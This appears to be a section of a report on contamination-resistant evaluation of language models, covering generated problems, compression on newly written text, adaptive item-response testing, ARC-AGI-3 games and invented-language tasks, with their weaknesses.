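A held-out set becomes less reliable with use, so some testers replace it with a procedure that supplies examples during the test. A program can generate new problems or collect newly published text. An adaptive test chooses or creates each example based on the model's earlier answers. The model has usually not seen exact copies of these examples, but it may still have been trained on many of the same kind, even though people who build such tests often describe them as free of contamination.

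### Problems generated from rules

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, wrote programs that generate 44 types of problem, from simple arithmetic to Sudoku. Each test item goes through four steps:

1. The program chooses a size that leaves the model enough room to write out a full answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving a stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens.
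2. It generates a problem of that size from a random seed, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices.
3. A solver finds every correct answer and drops the problem if there are none.
4. The model answers, and the answer counts as right if it is on the solver's list.

The third step matters because some problems have many correct answers. There are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and an answer key with only one of them would mark the other 91 wrong.

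The researchers calculate that each type of problem has more than 10¹⁵ possible cases. If a model's training data contains fewer than 10¹² examples, the chance that a new problem is among them is below 1 in 1,000.

This calculation overcounts some types of problem because it multiplies settings by random seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem. A four-by-four Sudoku has only 288 completed grids. Even if the program can show or hide any of the 16 cells, there are at most 288 × 2¹⁶ puzzles with a single solution, or about 19 million. A developer could generate and train on all of them.

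The experiments also all used the same seed, 42. This makes the results repeatable, but anyone with the generator can now reproduce the exact test and its answers. A safer method is to draw a new seed for each round of testing, give every model in that round the same problems, and publish the seed afterwards.

The guarantee of 1 in 1,000 covers only exact matches. Even with a new seed, a developer could train the model on millions of other problems from the same generator. The test would then contain new numbers in a familiar kind of problem, and the model's gains might only be shallow generalisation.

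Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K reach only about 50% on generated problems, and conclude that older tests overstate reasoning ability. But GSM8K consists of school word problems, while the comparison uses the hardest generated tasks, such as Sudoku and graph colouring. This difference in difficulty could explain the gap even if the models had memorised nothing.

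A generator also needs a way to compute the right answer. For research results, this means running an experiment, so the method works only where experiments take few resources. For example, anyone can train networks on Ren and colleagues' made-up datasets and see which training method does best.

### Predicting newly written text

Fresh text needs no answer key if the tester only measures how well a model predicts it. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 text samples in July 2026, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and program code. They removed near-duplicates, cut long documents to a common length, and tested 80 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

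Their measure comes from data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, and better predictions save more space:

compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₜ) ÷ (8 × number of bytes)

As in the formula for perplexity, each *p* is a token's probability and *t* is the number of tokens. A byte is 8 bits and holds one ordinary English letter. A rate of 10% means the text would shrink to a tenth of its size, so lower is better. Unlike perplexity, this rate allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently, because it divides by bytes.

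Gemma 4 31B had the best overall rate, 6.00%, compared with 9.88% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Models with better rates on technical text also scored higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is only weak evidence that the two tests measure the same ability, because larger models do better on both.

New publication dates don't guarantee new content. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen copies of the same text, and say they must refresh the collection regularly. New documents can also contain old passages, such as a standard software licence or a routine description of a laboratory method.

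A larger problem for measuring intuition about research is that results make up a tiny part of a paper. Gemma 4 31B's compression rate on computer science papers was 6.59%, so a passage of 10,000 letters takes about 5,270 bits. Suppose one word in the passage states whether a method helped. A model that gave the two possibilities equal probability would need one bit for that word. Being certain of the right answer would save that bit and lower the rate by about 0.001 percentage points. Nearly all of the score therefore reflects grammar, vocabulary, style and general knowledge of the subject. BrainBench avoids this problem by comparing two versions of a text that differ only in the result.

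The model also learns from the document as it reads. Tan and colleagues measured 54 models on longer scientific papers and found that prediction generally improved further into the text. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by 1.70 percentage points between the second kilobyte and the stretch from 16 to 32 kilobytes. Later parts of papers may be easier for any reader to predict, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two models improved by different amounts on the same papers. RWKV7-7.2B predicted better than Qwen3-8B by 0.07 points near the beginning, but worse by 0.37 points in the last stretch. Qwen3-8B made better use of what it had just read, so which model ranks higher depends on which part of the document the tester scores.

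### Choosing questions to suit the model

A question that every strong model gets right says little about which strong model is best. School and university examiners have long dealt with this by giving each student questions of suitable difficulty. The usual method relies on item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In a common version,

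probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that probability rises with ability around that point. Strong models do hardly better than weak ones on a question with a low *a*, which may mean that the question is badly worded or that its answer key is wrong.

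The next question should be the one that reveals most about ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the method to safety tests, gives the standard measure:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

*P* is the probability of a right answer at the current estimate of ability. Information is highest when *P* is 50%, and doubling *a* quadruples that maximum.

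Suppose a test has three questions. Before the test, the tester assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first estimate is 0.

| Question | Difficulty (*b*) | Discrimination (*a*) | Chance of a right answer at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.56 | already asked |
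| Hard | 1 | 1.5 | 18% | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The medium question is the most informative, so the tester asks it first. If the model gets it right, its most probable ability rises to 0.49. At that level, the hard question is more informative than the easy one, so the tester asks it next. A wrong answer lowers this estimate to 0.25, and a right answer raises it to 1.01. If the second answer is wrong, the standard error has fallen only from 1 to about 0.71, and the easy question would add little information. A real test therefore needs many more questions.

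Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to six public benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during training. To check the estimates, they compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

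| Questions asked | Random questions, share correct | Random questions, estimated ability | Chosen questions, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from estimating ability instead of counting right answers. Choosing the questions mainly makes the scores steadier. With 100 chosen questions, the scores fluctuated about a third as much from one point in training to the next as they did with 100 random ones. The method also picked fewer mislabelled questions on MMLU, with an average of 0.01 in a chosen set of 100 compared with 0.75 in a random set.

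The method asks fewer questions, but a model may still have seen them, because all six benchmarks were public. It also uses the most informative questions most often. The starting estimate is the same for every model, so the first question is too. The second question is one of only two, depending on whether the first answer was right, and the third is one of at most four. The first five questions therefore come from a group of no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31, however large the collection is. A developer who runs the test often will soon have seen them all. Choosing at random among the ten most informative questions at each step would spread the use over more questions but make the estimate somewhat less precise.

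A leaked question can also distort the score more than it would in an ordinary test. In the example above, a model that remembered the answer to the hard question would get an ability of 1.01 instead of 0.25. The difficulty values may also be wrong if some of the 102 models had seen the questions. Hofmann and colleagues designed the method for checking a model repeatedly during training, so a developer who acts on the scores also faces the problem of adaptive reuse.

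Secret or newly written questions are harder to use this way, because a tester needs many models' answers to them before the test can begin. Sending the questions to commercial services would expose them, and the open models a tester can run privately are usually weaker than the ones under study. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model solved. It therefore can't tell the hardest questions apart, which matter most for testing a model stronger than all the earlier ones.

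### Environments without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what its actions do and how to win.

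Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It scores a model on how few actions it needs:

score for a level = (actions by a good human player ÷ actions by the model)²

The foundation limits the credit a model gets for beating the human. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model scores 25% on that level. If the model took 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. A model that tries moves blindly may finish a level but will score close to zero.

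When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 games that the ARC Prize foundation uses to test commercial models, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model ran in the foundation's standard harness (the software around a model), which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with a different setup, a "Provider Adapter". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with this kind of setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

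A difference of 37 points for one model means that these scores measure the model together with its harness. The foundation had seen this before the launch, when it paid researchers who had looked at only three of the public games to write harnesses. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different game. People had supplied the harness's strategies, which suited some games and not others.

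### A colour code that nobody had mentioned

The older ARC-AGI tests show how a model can become familiar with secret puzzles. Their tasks reach a model as grids of numbers, and the test's makers assign a colour to each number. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 "Green" and 6 "Magenta" in its reasoning, although the prompt had not named the test or mentioned any colours. Someone who knew the ten colours but not which number each one stood for would guess both correctly only one time in 90.

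So the model had almost certainly learned about ARC-AGI in training. It could have done so without seeing the secret tasks, because the public tasks use the same code. Chollet and colleagues believe this familiarity helped the model, but they can't measure by how much or tell whether Google trained on such tasks deliberately.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could prepare for the secret tasks without seeing them. The developer asks a model to invent similar tasks and solve them, keeps the solutions that a checking program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, a secret one may closely resemble something the model has practised. The model then has little left to work out during the test, which was meant to measure its ability to work out unfamiliar tasks.

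Practice on generated tasks is common in ARC Prize's own competitions. The team that won in 2025 used it heavily and scored 24% on the secret tasks of ARC-AGI-2. That team also trained its model further during the test, so the practice alone doesn't explain the whole score. Faisal reports that the winning score rose to 91.25% in 2026. These results show progress on the puzzles, but they don't show how well the same systems would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

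For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the secret games differ from the 25 public ones. It also checked new games against one another. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. These measures make practice on the public games less useful. But the secret games are also designed to be harder, so a model's lower score on them wouldn't show how much it had gained from practising on games like the public ones. Measuring that would require a second secret set, as hard as the first but built from the public games' mechanics.

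The foundation also wants its main ranking to exclude models that have trained on imitation games, but it has no way to check whether a commercial model has.

### Languages invented for the test

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used invented languages to test whether models can follow a rule when familiar word patterns suggest a different answer. The prompts stated the rules but gave no example answers. The models only had to apply the rules, whereas ARC-AGI-3 also requires models to discover them.

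One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. When the prompt presented these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical answer. When the prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in English, they made up 0.2%, so the model was not just repeating pairs from the prompt.

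Another task was to translate between two invented systems. The endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first system but the future, past and present in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. In the hardest task, the right answer used numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement with the answer key, Qwen3 scored 0.65 when it could reason first, GPT-4o 0.06, and two other models 0.

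To check whether the models had seen the material, the researchers searched eight public collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated documents. The search can't cover GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, and it would miss a similar rule worded differently. Puzzles about unknown languages are also common online, so the models may have practised applying unfamiliar grammars. There is good evidence that the models had not memorised these answers, but much weaker evidence that this kind of task was new to them.

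Invented rules may also stop being new to a model if a tester first tries them out in a chat service that remembers earlier conversations. Most careful testers would run preliminary tests, as Zimmerman and colleagues did before developing their automatic checks and choosing their models. Testers can turn off the memory, use a fresh account, and pilot with rules they won't use in the final test.

### Intuition brought to the test and learning during it

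A model can score well in an unfamiliar game because it starts with sound expectations or because it learns quickly. Only the expectations count as intuition here, because what the model learns during the test comes from the game itself. The test designs differ in how much the model can learn during the test.

| Design | What the model can learn during the test | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
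| Generated problems | Nothing, if each has its own prompt | Skill the model brings to that type of problem |
| Newly written text | The document's subject, terms and style | Both, with more learning later in the document |
| Questions chosen by ability | Nothing, if the model gets no feedback | Whatever the original questions measure |
| Games without instructions | The rules and the goal | Learning during the test |
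| Invented languages | The rules, which the prompt states | Applying new instructions |

None of the tests in the table was designed to measure research intuition. BeyondBench comes closest to excluding learning during the test, but most of its problems require the model to carry out a known procedure, which may take thousands of tokens. Choosing questions to match the model's ability would let a good test of research intuition use fewer questions, but logic puzzles chosen this way still wouldn't measure research intuition.

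A tester can separate intuition from learning by asking for predictions before the model has received any feedback. In a game, the model could predict what each key will do before pressing any, then predict again after ten actions. The first predictions measure its intuition, and the improvement measures its learning. ARC-AGI-3's score doesn't separate the two, since it counts exploratory moves and well-planned ones together.

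The same method works for research if the experiments are cheap. A program could generate many small machine-learning problems, each with several possible changes to test. For each problem, the model forecasts the effect of one change, sees the result, and forecasts the next:

learning during the test = average score on later forecasts − average score on first forecasts

The changes have to come in random order, because otherwise the later ones might be easier. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave records of past experiments to Claude Opus 5, but in this test the results arrive one at a time.

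This design uses up problems quickly, because each supplies only one forecast made without feedback. Collecting 100 such forecasts requires 100 problems that reveal little about one another.
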